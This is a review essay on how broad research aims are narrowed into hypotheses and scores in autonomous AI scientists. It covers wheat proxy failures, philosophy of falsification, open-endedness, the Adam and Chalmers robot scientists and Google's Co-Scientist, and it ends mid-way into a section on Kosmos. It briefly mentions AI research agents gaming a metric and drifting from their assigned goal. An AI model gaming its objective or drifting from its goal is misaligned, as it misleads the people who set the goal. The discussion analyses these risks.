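# Research Goals and Open-Endedness in Autonomous AI Scientists

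## Research aims, questions and testable hypotheses

An autonomous AI scientist is a computer system that carries out research with little human input, from choosing an idea to writing up the result. Most current systems are built around a large language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Ordinary software, called a scaffold, gives the model tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop. The system reads papers, proposes something to test, runs the test (usually as computer code, occasionally on laboratory robots), analyses the data and writes up the findings. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, survey the field and stress the feedback between these stages, which allows researchers' systems to use new evidence when choosing what to do next.

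*From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts systems by how much they decide for themselves. At the lowest level, a person chooses the data and the error to minimise, and the program returns predictions. At a higher level, an agent (a model that takes actions through tools) carries out a chain of steps alone, but a person still supplies the hypothesis. At the level the paper calls full agentic discovery, the system forms, tests and revises its own hypotheses, while people set broad directions and check the discoveries. The paper also sketches a future level at which systems would invent new instruments and theoretical frameworks.

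Even the most autonomous AI scientist has to get its purpose from somewhere. Worthwhile purposes tend to be broad, but a computer can act only on something narrower, so a person or a program has to translate the broad purpose into narrower goals.

### From an aim to a score

Five terms help in following that translation. The example is a problem that plant breeders really work on.

| Term | Meaning | In wheat |
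|---|---|---|
| Research aim | A broad direction that no single experiment can confirm or refute | Make wheat yield more in dry years |
| Research question | A bounded question within an aim, with some idea of what would count as an answer | Which root traits raise grain yield when water is short? |
| Testable hypothesis | A statement that predicts an observation and would lose credit if the observation failed | Wheat with a deletion in the gene *OPRIII-B1* yields at least 5 per cent more than sister lines without it, when no rain falls from flowering to harvest |
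| Objective function | A computable score that a system tries to raise | Average tonnes of grain per hectare on the drought plots |
| Proxy | A measurable quantity in place of the thing people want | Root length in seedlings |

The gene and the deletion exist, but the claim about yield and the 5 per cent figure are illustrations. To test the claim, a breeder would sow near-isogenic lines (plants almost identical except at the gene in question) in randomised plots under rain shelters, weigh the grain, and repeat the trial over several sites and years.

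Each step from aim to question to hypothesis adds precision but excludes alternatives. Moving from the aim to a question about roots rules out earlier flowering, leaves that lose less water, new sowing dates and irrigation. Roots are a reasonable choice. Rye roots recover up to 93 per cent of the available nitrate in the field, against 57 per cent for wheat, according to figures in *Introgression of rye chromosome arm 1RS enhances climate resilience*, and breeders worldwide cross a piece of rye chromosome into wheat because it raises yield, particularly under stress. But the answer may differ between varieties. Of the ten winter wheat varieties in *Linking root length and surface area to yield*, three showed a link between yield and roots in the topsoil, four with roots in the subsoil, one with both and two with neither.

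The hypothesis is narrower still, covering only one gene and drought after flowering. *Dosage differences in 12-OXOPHYTODIENOATE REDUCTASE genes modulate wheat root growth* reports an experiment in which researchers used gene editing to cut 32 base pairs out of *OPRIII-B1*, in a wheat line with duplicated wheat and rye versions of the gene. The seminal roots, the first to grow from the seed, were 28 per cent longer than in sister plants. This is good evidence about root length but none about grain. Predicting more grain from longer roots assumes that long roots in young plants become deep roots in mature ones, that there is water at that depth, and that the plant turns the water into grain at the right time. The hypothesis also leaves out a dry spring, which may be what the farmer is worried about.

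The trial then takes place in particular fields and weather, and even a clear difference in yield may not answer the original question. *Identification of SNPs and Candidate Genes Associated with Major Drought Tolerance QTL* acknowledges that yield data from a seven-day drought do not show whether a plant tolerated dry soil or avoided it.

The last step, to a score, can lose the aim altogether, as a well-documented case in wheat shows. The gene *GW2* limits grain size. Wheat carries three copies, and plants with all three knocked out make bigger grains. Grain weight looked like a good target for breeding because it is a component of yield and is more heritable than yield itself. *Increased grain weight conferred by GW2 mutations in wheat* (Simmonds, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports trials of the triple mutants beside normal sister lines under ordinary English farm conditions. At the field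 stations of six commercial breeders, thousand-grain weight rose at every site, by 18.2 per cent on average. Yield barely changed, at 8.912 tonnes per hectare for the mutants and 8.905 for the normal plants, because the mutants made about 15 per cent fewer grains. In three further years of trials at a single site, the mutants' grains were 21.3 per cent heavier but their yield was 4.6 per cent lower.

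An automated breeder with grain weight as its objective function would have recorded a large and repeatable success. But the proxy failed, because a wheat plant that grows larger grains grows fewer of them. People often discuss such failures under Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, worry about research policies that game the metric, but no gaming was involved here.

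Measuring yield directly would have caught this, but yield is a proxy too. The piece of rye chromosome mentioned above comes with poor bread-making quality (Howell, Hale and colleagues, 2014, *Mapping a region within the 1RS.1BL translocation in common wheat*), which a score in tonnes per hectare would not measure.

Krenn and Champion want computable versions of vague aims such as understanding, curiosity and surprise. For the SciMuse project, more than a hundred research group leaders of the Max Planck Society rated how interesting they found AI-generated research ideas. The project now has over four thousand rated ideas, but Krenn and Champion write that they still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting. A program could learn to predict the ratings, but a high predicted rating would not necessarily indicate a good research direction, and there is no obvious way to measure how good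 a direction is.

### What a failed trial refutes

Suppose the edited wheat yields no more than its sister lines. What should the breeder, or the machine, give up?

In *Science as Falsification*, the philosopher Popper (1963) counted a theory as scientific only if some conceivable observation would conflict with it. Einstein's theory of gravitation predicted that starlight would bend near the sun, and the eclipse observations of 1919 could have shown that it did not. Alfred Adler's psychology could not be tested this way, because feelings of inferiority could be used to explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who dies saving one. Popper also wanted researchers to agree beforehand on which observations would count as a refutation. The wheat hypothesis includes the 5 per cent figure and the dates for this reason, since almost any harvest could be reconciled with the vaguer claim that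 "the deletion improves drought resilience".

No harvest can refute the aim "make wheat yield more in dry years", for the simpler reason that it is an instruction and predicts nothing. People can still drop it because it is too expensive or no longer needed. Popper did not think untestable ideas were worthless, and he held that nearly all scientific theories began as myths. There is nothing wrong with an untestable aim as long as nobody mistakes it for a finding.

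A failed prediction doesn't conclusively refute a hypothesis either, because the prediction follows only from the hypothesis together with auxiliary assumptions, a point philosophers credit to Pierre Duhem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* sets out the logic. If the hypothesis H and the assumptions A are both true, then we observe O. If we don't observe O, at least one of H and A is false, but logic does not tell us which. In the wheat trial, A includes the assumptions that the sheltered plots were dry, that the subsoil held water and that equal numbers of plants came up on both sides. The last of these can easily fail. When Simmonds and colleagues sowed their large-grained mutants at three densities, fewer mutant than normal plants established at all three, though the difference was significant only at the highest.

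*Strong Inference* (Platt, 1964) recommends that scientists write down several rival hypotheses, devise an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, run it cleanly, and repeat with whatever remains. If the edited wheat does perform better, its roots may reach deeper water, it may ripen early and escape the worst of the drought, or it may grow fewer shoots and save water for later. Plots with a dry subsoil would help to separate these explanations, because the advantage should disappear there if it comes from deep water. Platt suggested asking of any experiment which hypothesis it could disprove, and complained that whole fields had stopped asking: "We measure, we define, we compute, we analyze, but we do not exclude." The complaint matters more when a machine can run a thousand analyses overnight. However, the method chooses only among the explanations somebody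 has thought to write down, so if the true one isn't on the list, a false one can be accepted because the others were excluded.

Popper and Platt both deal with hypotheses one round at a time. *Science and Pseudoscience* (Lakatos, 1973) considers the research programme, which spans many rounds. A programme has a hard core of claims that its members decline to give up, a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust when predictions fail, and a set of techniques for solving problems. In Newton's programme, the laws of motion and gravity were the core. When a planet strayed from its predicted path, astronomers looked for an unknown planet before they doubted the laws. Lakatos thought this reasonable as long as the programme kept predicting new facts and some of those predictions came true, as when Halley's comet returned on schedule after seventy-two years. He called a programme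 degenerating if its members only revised it to accommodate each failure.

For the wheat breeder the core might be "roots limit yield in dry years". After a failed trial the breeder may add that the deletion helps only where water lies deep in the soil. That is fair if it leads to a new prediction, that yield will rise on deep soils but not on shallow ones, and the prediction holds up. If the breeder makes a new excuse for every bad site, the programme is in trouble. Lakatos therefore offers a test of whether a change of course is honest, but he sets no deadline and gives only weak guidance on when to stop. He said new programmes may need decades. The view that the earth circles the sun implies a small shift in the nearest stars, and astronomers kept to that view for nearly three centuries before anyone detected the shift.

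### Open-endedness

Some researchers want systems that keep making discoveries without a fixed end point. They call this open-endedness, the capacity to keep producing results that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, formally defines the term.

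A system produces a sequence of artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, which might be papers, designs or strategies for a game. An observer watches them arrive and keeps a statistical model for predicting later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error, or loss, in predicting artifact T after seeing only the first t artifacts, and E for the average over any randomness in the system. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions. The first is novelty:

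for all t and all T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment and pick any future artifact, and some later artifact will be harder still to predict. The second is learnability:

for all T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

This condition requires any given future artifact to become easier to predict as the observer sees more of the history. Hughes and colleagues admit that this is strict, since a single artifact that doesn't improve prediction would violate it, and they suggest a looser version in which such failures need only be improbable.

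Television static illustrates why both novelty and learnability are required. An observer can gradually learn the statistics of the static, but after that only randomness remains, so the static is no longer novel. If someone keeps switching the set to a new, arbitrary kind of noise, the surprises return, but the earlier kinds don't help the observer predict the next one, so the sequence isn't learnable. A good research laboratory meets both conditions. A student who knows Newton's mechanics will find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder, but reading the earlier papers helps with the later ones.

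Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. To a mouse, the designs are novel but not learnable. To an engineering student, they are novel and learnable, while a superintelligent alien may find nothing new in them. How long the observer watches also matters. AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on billions of possible tasks in a simulated 3D world, kept showing new abilities for about a month of training and then began to level off. The observer also chooses the loss, and so decides which features are worth predicting. A student reading a paper, for example, attends to its method and ignores its font. The observer must choose the loss before knowing anything about the system. Otherwise, they could judge any system open-ended by ignoring what it produced.

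The observer's interests enter the definition only through this choice of loss, and the definition does not measure worth at all. An agent could satisfy it by designing wheat with increasingly strange root systems, each hard to predict but a little easier for someone who had studied the earlier ones, without ever increasing the yield. Choosing a loss that tracks yield would not solve this, because the loss measures how well the observer predicts the yield, not how high the yield is. A series of increasingly surprising crop failures would therefore also qualify. Hughes and colleagues write that in a domain as broad as all of mathematics or all proteins, an open-ended system may end up producing "obscure theorems" and "useless proteins". They consider it an unsolved problem to direct such a system effectively without ending its open-endedness.

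Research can also be useful without being open-ended. Krenn and two physicists used AI algorithms to design gravitational wave detectors, and got more than a dozen designs that should, in theory, be more sensitive than existing ones. After half a year of analysis, they could not find the idea behind the designs. The designs may be very valuable, but people have so far learned little from them. Similarly, a plant breeder who releases one excellent drought-proof variety and then retires has done useful work, but it was not open-ended.

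Other general-purpose objectives have the same gap. Wei and colleagues write the goal of a fully autonomous scientist as choosing actions to maximise

E[ Σ γᵗ I(Hₜ; sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here I is the information gained about the current hypotheses Hₜ when action aₜ takes the system from state sₜ to state sₜ₊₁, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later gains. The system may rewrite its hypotheses, so it could score well by learning a lot about hypotheses that matter to nobody. A system scored on Bayesian surprise, the size of the change in an observer's beliefs when evidence arrives, could do the same.

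### Five choices in any project

Autonomous research projects differ in who states the goal, what form it takes, who may change it, what stops the work and who judges the result.

A research goal may come from a scientist, a funder, a company or the AI system itself. Krenn and Champion expect people to keep setting the grand directions and allocating resources, and Guo and colleagues argue that problem framing, critical judgment and accountability will stay with human researchers. These are expectations about how science should or will work, and some systems may already depart from them.

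A goal can be a sentence in plain language, a dataset with no question attached, a finished hypothesis or a formula. A sentence keeps more of the aim than a formula does, but the system can misread it. A formula removes that ambiguity but leaves out anything its author forgot to include.

Changes of goal are harder to judge, because it matters a lot which level of goal changes. Replacing a hypothesis after a failed trial is ordinary science, but replacing yield with grain weight because grain weight is the number going up is not, even though both may look like an edit to a line of text in the system's notes. Goals can also change without anyone deciding to change them, as in goal drift, where an agent gradually departs from the goal or instructions it was given.

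No result completes a research aim, so an aim provides no stopping point, and an open-ended system has none by definition. Testing a hypothesis gives the work an endpoint, at least for a single round. Otherwise, the work ends when the score passes a threshold, a person intervenes, or the money or computing time runs out.

The judge may be an experiment, an expert, another language model or a verifier, which is an automatic check of whether an output succeeds. A judge that relies only on a score will miss whatever the score does not measure. In the trials of large-grained wheat, the grain analyser recorded a gain of 18 per cent at the six breeders' sites, but harvesting with a combine showed no increase in yield.

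## Robot scientists that derive hypotheses from a model

In the most constrained form of autonomous research, people fix the aim and the kind of question, and the machine generates the hypotheses. Adam, a robot that the computer scientist Ross King and colleagues completed at Aberystwyth University in Wales at the end of 2005, worked this way. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) calls Adam the first machine to make new discoveries through cycles of forming hypotheses and testing them in a physical laboratory. Adam had no language model and derived its hypotheses from a description of yeast metabolism written in formal logic. In 2026, King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden reported a successor that combines this approach with language models.

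### Adam and the missing genes

Most reactions in a yeast cell need an enzyme, a protein that speeds the reaction up, and one or more genes encode each enzyme. Biochemists were confident that yeast had certain enzymes but did not know which genes encoded them. King's team called these orphan enzymes, and Adam's task was to find their genes.

The team gave Adam a logical model of what biologists knew about yeast metabolism. The model contains 1,087 reactions, 821 metabolites (the small molecules that reactions consume and produce) and 1,166 genes, of which 226 are placeholders for genes that nobody had yet identified (Whelan and King, 2008, *Using a logical model to predict the growth of yeast*).

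The model can predict whether a strain will grow after losing a gene. The program starts with a pool of compounds made up of the nutrients in the growth medium and a short list of compounds found in every cell. It deletes the reactions that depend on the missing gene, runs every remaining reaction whose ingredients are in the pool, adds the products to the pool, and repeats until nothing new appears. If the pool ends up with all the essential compounds, such as the amino acids, the program predicts growth. About four-fifths of these predictions were right, but a program that always predicted growth would have scored almost as well, because most yeast strains survive the loss of a single gene.

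Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, explain how the software turned a gap in the model into a hypothesis. It picked an enzyme with no known yeast gene, looked up genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms, and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each match became a candidate gene for the enzyme. One hypothesis, for example, was that the gene *YER152C* encodes 2-aminoadipate transaminase, an enzyme that yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine. The program was proposing a new fact that would fill a gap in its model, a kind of inference that logicians call abduction.

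To get a testable prediction from a hypothesis about what a gene encodes, the software used the model to work out which nutrients should change the growth of a strain without the gene. Adam then grew that strain and ordinary yeast, each with and without the nutrient, in many replicates. If the hypothesis was right, the nutrient should affect the two strains differently. Adam could set up about a thousand such experiments a day, and each typically lasted four days.

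Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes. For 18 of them, the two strains responded significantly differently (P < 0.05). Twelve of the 18 were new. Another five already had strong support in papers that Adam's database did not reflect, so those enzymes were not really orphans, but the agreement is good evidence that the method works. The remaining one was probably wrong. The literature also supported one of the two hypotheses that failed, so Adam's experiments could miss a true hypothesis. To check more directly, members of the team purified the proteins from the three genes that Adam had linked to 2-aminoadipate transaminase. All three showed the predicted activity, which may settle a fifty-year-old puzzle.

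### Choosing the next experiment

Even a robot this fast cannot run every possible experiment. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* describes an earlier trial in which King's team worked on how to choose between them. The task was to rediscover the roles of eight well-understood yeast genes. Nine available nutrients gave 512 combinations per gene, or 4,096 experiments in total. The team allowed only single nutrients and pairs, which left 360 experiments, and even those would have taken more than 180 days.

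A useful experiment is one on which the surviving hypotheses disagree. Sverchkov and Craven (2017), in *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, give a common way to measure this. If M hypotheses remain and lₓ of them predict outcome x, the expected information from experiment e is

H(e) = − Σₓ (lₓ/M) log₂(lₓ/M)

Suppose eight equally likely hypotheses remain. If four predict growth and four predict none, the experiment provides one bit of information and eliminates half of them whatever the result. If seven predict growth, the expected information is 0.54 bits, and if all eight do, it is zero. Choosing experiments by this measure is close to Platt's advice to look for experiments that exclude something, and a computer can calculate it.

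The most expensive nutrient cost over 900 times as much as the cheapest, so King's team had their program choose the experiment that minimised the expected cost of reaching an answer. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) reports that this strategy cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random, and that it was competitive with human performance.

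The team capped each run at five rounds, or ten days. For five of the eight genes, the best available answer was still a list of two to four enzymes, because the laboratory lacked the nutrients needed to distinguish between them.

### Eve

King's second robot, Eve, dates from 2009 and searches for drugs. People give it a biological target, and it looks for compounds that act on that target. In the design that Sparkes and colleagues describe, Eve screens compounds from a library of 14,400 until it has enough hits, then retests those hits. It then uses a statistical model of how chemical structure relates to activity to decide what to try next. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* reports Eve's finding that TNP-470, an anti-cancer compound, strongly inhibits an enzyme from one of the malaria parasites.

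King treats the two robots as forerunners of different traditions. Adam chose experiments to decide between explicit hypotheses, while Eve mostly searched for compounds that scored well in an assay. The 2026 system uses Eve's hardware but chooses experiments the way Adam did.

### The 2026 system at Chalmers

Chalmers announced the new system on 30 September 2026. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), the announcement, quotes Ievgeniia Tiukova, one of the researchers, as saying that the system "could identify promising biological questions". The questions in the underlying paper, *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026), all have much the same form: does adding a certain nutrient change how well yeast withstands a certain stress? The language model was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o,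 so the experiments are a poor guide to what newer models could do in the same role.

To generate hypotheses, the system started with about 60,000 facts from public databases, such as which chemicals harm yeast strains that lack a particular gene. A logic program searched these facts for recurring patterns and produced 735 rules, each describing a group of strains. The system then compared the rules with an existing dataset of amino acid levels in 4,678 strains. If the strains that fit a rule tended to have unusually high or low levels of an amino acid, that link became a hypothesis. This produced 1,933 hypotheses covering 16 amino acids. For example, strains that tolerate lithium badly tend to contain little arginine, which suggests that extra arginine would help yeast withstand lithium.

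For each amino acid it investigates, the system takes the hypothesis with the strongest statistical association. It also picks a different amino acid with no such association as a control. GPT-4o explains the hypothesis and drafts several experimental plans, and a second GPT-4o agent picks one based on relevance to yeast physiology, safety and fit with the instructions. A person checks the chosen plan for safety. A third agent rewrites it in a fixed format, and the system checks the result against the original hypothesis and the laboratory's constraints. If the plan fails this check, the agent tries again, up to three times.

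Robots then prepare the cultures and grow them for 20 hours, and a mass spectrometer measures what is inside the cells. To evaluate the outcome, the software fits a statistical model, which in simplified form is

log(growth) = a + b·stress + c·dose + d·(stress × dose)

Here stress is 1 if the harmful chemical is present and 0 if not, and dose is the amount of added nutrient. The numbers b and c measure the effect of each alone. The hypothesis is about d, which shows whether the nutrient makes the stress more or less harmful. If the control nutrient has a similar effect, the result isn't specific to the nutrient in the hypothesis.

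Brunnsåker and colleagues ran experiments on seven hypotheses from the original list and on one follow-up, and checked a ninth against data they already had.

| Added nutrient and stress | Predicted effect on resistance | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Arginine, caffeine | Lower | Lower |
| Glutamate, spermine | Lower | Lower |
| Glutamate, formic acid | Lower | Higher, but the control raised it far more |
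| Glutamine, acetic acid | Higher | Lower, and the control did the same |
| Lysine, concentrated sugar | Lower | Higher |
| Arginine, lithium | Higher | Little change |
| Proline, lactic acid | Higher | Little change |
| Aminoadipate, formic acid (follow-up) | Higher | Higher |
| Proline, formic acid (existing data) | Lower | Little change |

Of the seven original predictions, two were right, three got the direction wrong, and two concerned effects that barely appeared. This is no better than guessing the direction, but seven predictions are too few to say much about the method.

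The result for arginine and caffeine is the most convincing. Caffeine alone cut growth by 53.4 per cent, and each additional millimole of arginine per litre cut it by a further 19.0 per cent beyond what the separate effects would explain. Arginine also built up inside the cells, as the hypothesis required. The interaction has a plausible mechanism, since caffeine inhibits a protein complex that helps control growth, and arginine is closely linked to that complex's activity. Glutamate made yeast more sensitive to spermine, but glutamate levels inside the cells did not clearly rise, so the cause may be something the cells make from glutamate.

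The system based the follow-up on its own data. It looked for chemicals whose levels in the cells correlated with better growth in formic acid, and picked the highest-ranked one that the laboratory had in stock, aminoadipate. Adding aminoadipate reduced the harm from formic acid by about 7 per cent per millimole per litre, but both chemicals are very toxic to yeast, and Brunnsåker and colleagues warn that this may distort the result. The measured level of aminoadipate in the cells also changed in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

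In the earlier formic acid experiment, the control, alanine, had a much larger effect, almost cancelling out the damage from the acid. The system counted this as evidence that glutamate's effect was not specific. A biologist seeing the same plate might have dropped glutamate and started investigating alanine.

People still prepared stock solutions and reference samples, carried some plates between machines, moved files between computers that were not networked, and reviewed safety. Brunnsåker and colleagues write that the system needs no human intellectual input "beyond defining the framework's scope and limitations". That exception is large because it includes the aim, the form of the questions and the rule for ranking them. Adam relied on similar human work. According to the University of Cambridge, two of its researchers helped build Adam's model and designed the basic format of the experiments,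 including the growth conditions.

### Testable hypotheses and a finite list

One advantage of the formal model is that it can be limited to what a laboratory can test. Brunnsåker and colleagues kept only facts about things their laboratory could act on, so each hypothesis pairs something the robots can do with something they can measure.

The tests still depend on auxiliary assumptions. The hypotheses are about nutrient levels inside cells, but the robots can only change the levels outside. When extra glutamate fails to raise the level inside, the experiment cannot show whether the original claim is true. The caffeine hypothesis was that cells with less arginine resist caffeine better, and the robots tested it by adding arginine and checking whether resistance fell. That test is reasonable if the relationship is roughly linear, as the statistical analysis assumes, but the inference does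 not follow otherwise.

A finite list also allows a search to end when one hypothesis remains, when no available experiment would separate those left, or when existing data already give an answer. The last row of the table shows the third case. Proline had served as a control in the aminoadipate experiment, so the database contained results that counted against the new hypothesis before anyone spent money on testing it. The Chalmers study did not finish its search, however, and examined only eight of the 1,933 hypotheses on its list.

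Gower (2026), in *Knowledge models and inference frameworks for scientific discovery*, defends this general approach. Gower argues that machine discovery should be a form of active learning, in which a program chooses the data it learns from, rather than reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to maximise a reward. A reward for good science would be hard to define and would take a lot of resources to evaluate. Gower would instead judge hypotheses by their internal consistency, their consistency with outside knowledge and their predictive accuracy. However, a hypothesis could do well on all three and still be of no use to anyone.

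### What the model leaves out

Adam's probable mistake shows the main cost of working inside a model. The software proposed that the gene *YIL033C* encodes an enzyme called glutaminase. Adam tested this with 11 metabolites, and the result was among the statistically strongest of the 20. But the gene encodes part of a kinase, a type of protein that regulates other proteins, and the loss of that regulation could also explain the growth pattern. Adam's model had no way to represent control by kinases, so the rival explanation was never on the list, and more replicates of the same experiments would only have made the wrong answer look more certain. (Sparkes and colleagues note that the gene may do both jobs.)

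Their remedy is a richer model, which would deal with kinases, but somebody first has to notice that kinases are missing. King considers it unresolved how a machine could change its own representational language and invent concepts that its designers did not specify.

People also decide what is worth asking before the machine starts. Adam looked for the genes behind orphan enzymes because its builders thought they mattered. The Chalmers system generates hypotheses about amino acids because a suitable dataset existed, and it ranks them by the strength of an association, which has no particular connection to their importance. King writes that people are still better at identifying questions that are important "rather than merely tractable", and told Wik that human scientists remain essential for defining research priorities.

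Adam's builders anticipated the objection that its discoveries were implicit in how they had set up the problem. They accepted that the new knowledge was modest, but not that it was trivial. The physicists P. W. Anderson and E. Abrahams objected in a letter to *Science* titled "Machines fall short of revolutionary science". Byrne, Liakata and colleagues (2009) replied for Adam's team in *Make way for robot scientists*. However, revolutionary science may be the wrong standard. *Representation of research hypotheses* argues that most biomedical discoveries are factual statements, such as that a gene has a certain function or a drug can cure a certain disease. If so, a machine with a fixed vocabulary could do much useful work, provided people choose the vocabulary well.

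### What language models add

Language models could loosen these limits, but at Chalmers they did so only slightly. The logic program and the statistics produced the hypotheses before GPT-4o received them. GPT-4o connected these abstract hypotheses to practical experiments and suggested biological mechanisms, probably drawing on its training. Those mechanisms could add ideas that were not in the database. Brunnsåker and colleagues say that they made little use of the mechanisms but consider them a promising direction. They also say that ordinary rule-based programs could have replaced the language models in some steps, but would have taken more time and expertise to build.

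When a hypothesis combined several conditions, the language models also sometimes confused an increase with a decrease or misread how the conditions fitted together. To reduce these errors, Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest using newer models or making the models work directly with the structured database. The format checks can catch a plan that the laboratory cannot carry out, but they are less suited to catching a plausible mistake about biology. To catch those mistakes, the system relies mostly on a second call to the same language model, and then on the yeast experiments.

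## Kosmos and AI co-scientist: a goal written in plain language

At Chalmers, a logic program and a statistical test produced the hypotheses before any language model processed them. Google's Co-Scientist and Edison Scientific's Kosmos use language models to produce the hypotheses. A scientist writes what they want to know in ordinary sentences, and the system works out what might count as an answer. The scientist can ask about almost anything because no formal vocabulary limits the questions, but a few sentences can leave out a lot of what the scientist had in mind.

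### How Co-Scientist reads a goal

Google researchers first described Co-Scientist in February 2025, and *Nature* published a revised paper in May 2026. The system consists of several agents that all run Google's language model Gemini 2.0, with different instructions. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) explains that the goal can be a single sentence or a long document with hundreds of papers attached. The system condenses the goal into a short list of preferences, attributes and constraints.

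In the worked example, a scientist asks Co-Scientist for a new hypothesis about ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control muscles, and a feasible experiment to test it. The hypothesis should explain how ALS might arise from phosphorylation (the attachment of phosphate groups) of a protein in the nuclear pore, the channel through which molecules enter and leave a cell's nucleus. Co-Scientist turns this request into a preference for a novel hypothesis with a detailed mechanism, two attributes (novelty and feasibility), and two constraints (that the hypothesis should be correct and that it should be novel).

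This translation keeps little of the original goal. It mentions novelty three times and never mentions the nuclear pore, although the agents also receive the original goal. The requirement that hypotheses be correct is odder, because only an experiment could establish that. The system can only check whether a language model that has searched the literature rates a hypothesis as plausible, which is a proxy for correctness. Co-Scientist also applies five default standards to every project: a hypothesis should fit the goal, have no obvious flaws, be new, be testable and be safe.

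### The tournament

One agent generates hypotheses by searching the web and writing imaginary debates between experts. For ALS, it suggested that cell stress alters two pore proteins, which then trap the protein TDP-43 and disrupt transport in and out of the nucleus. To test this, it proposed stressing motor neurons grown from stem cells and measuring changes in the pore proteins.

A reviewing agent then looks for errors and for earlier publications of the same idea. In the ALS case, it objected that the hypothesis did not explain why motor neurons would be harmed more than other cells. Web search makes the agent much better at recognizing published ideas. When Gottweis and colleagues gave it already published ideas, it rated their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it.

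Hypotheses that get through review enter a tournament. Each starts with a rating of 1200 under Elo, the system that chess players use. A language model compares two hypotheses and names the better one, and for the leading contenders it first writes out a debate between scientists, usually of three to five turns. In the standard Elo formula, a hypothesis rated A should beat one rated B with probability

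P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

so a hypothesis at 1400 should beat one at 1200 about 76 per cent of the time. After each match the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more of them if the result was an upset. Elo ratings are relative, so a tournament of bad ideas also has a winner.

Another agent combines, simplifies or departs from the leading hypotheses. It enters the results as new competitors alongside the unchanged originals, so a bad revision can't destroy a good idea. A further agent collects recurring criticisms and adds them to every agent's instructions. The search ends when it reaches a preset budget of ideas or of matches per idea. During the run, the scientist can rewrite the goal, review hypotheses or add their own.

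Across 203 research goals, the Elo ratings of the best hypotheses rose as Co-Scientist used more computing time. This is limited evidence that the hypotheses improved, because language models assigned the ratings using the same criteria that the other agents were writing to satisfy. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Elo is not an independent measure of truth. They also asked experts to rank the outputs of four AI systems on 11 goals without knowing which system had produced each one. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), but this was only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

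### Laboratory tests of Co-Scientist

The laboratory results are more informative. The largest set concerns acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and the aim was drug repurposing, which means finding new uses for existing drugs. Oncologists chose five drugs from 30 top-ranked suggestions, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. However, these drugs already had some evidence behind them. One of the three, binimetinib, had even been through a clinical trial in patients with relapsed leukaemia, with limited success. (Co-Scientist proposed using it earlier in the disease.)

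Google's team then asked for candidates with no earlier preclinical evidence in this leukaemia. Experts picked three, and one, KIRA6, worked. It halved the viability of one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 for a non-leukaemic control line. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug was more toxic to the control cells than to those two lines.

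KIRA6 also fits the goal poorly because it lacks human safety data, which Co-Scientist's own review named as the biggest concern. Repurposing is attractive because existing drugs have known safety records. The request for novelty may have pushed the search away from well-studied drugs, whose safety is better known. A person reading the goal would probably have assumed that a candidate needed a known safety record.

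Of seven suggested drug combinations, five had a clear synergistic effect in one leukaemia cell line and three in another, but only two did in both. In a separate project on liver fibrosis (scarring of the liver), experts selected three of the system's proposed targets. Drugs against two of them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells, without poisoning the cells.

The best-known test came from microbiologists at Imperial College London. They had worked out, but not yet published, how certain pieces of mobile DNA that can carry antibiotic resistance spread between bacterial species. They gave Co-Scientist the question and a little background. Within two days, its top-ranked hypothesis was the one they had confirmed in the laboratory, that the DNA spreads by using the tails of many different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. This is good evidence that the system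 can find a true explanation, though it's a single case. It doesn't show whether the system can choose good questions, since the microbiologists supplied one they already knew had an interesting answer.

In all these projects, people set the goal and decided what to test. For the leukaemia combinations, a clinician spent less than an hour writing the goal and about three hours choosing among the results.

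Google is now giving individual researchers access to Co-Scientist through a tool called Hypothesis Generation. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the *Nature* paper, most of its computation goes into checking hypotheses against literature and data. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (August 2026), Schmidgall and colleagues extended Co-Scientist from proposing experiments to helping carry them out. In one project, they connected it to a semi-automated reactor to find a safer way of making MXenes, a family of very thin layered materials.

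### Kosmos and its world model

*Nature* published the Co-Scientist paper on the same day as a paper about Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse. Nature Asia reports that both teams expect a scientist to always be in the loop. Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse, released Robin's successor, Kosmos, in November 2025. In the first version, a scientist provided a goal and a dataset, then waited up to 12 hours for three or four reports.

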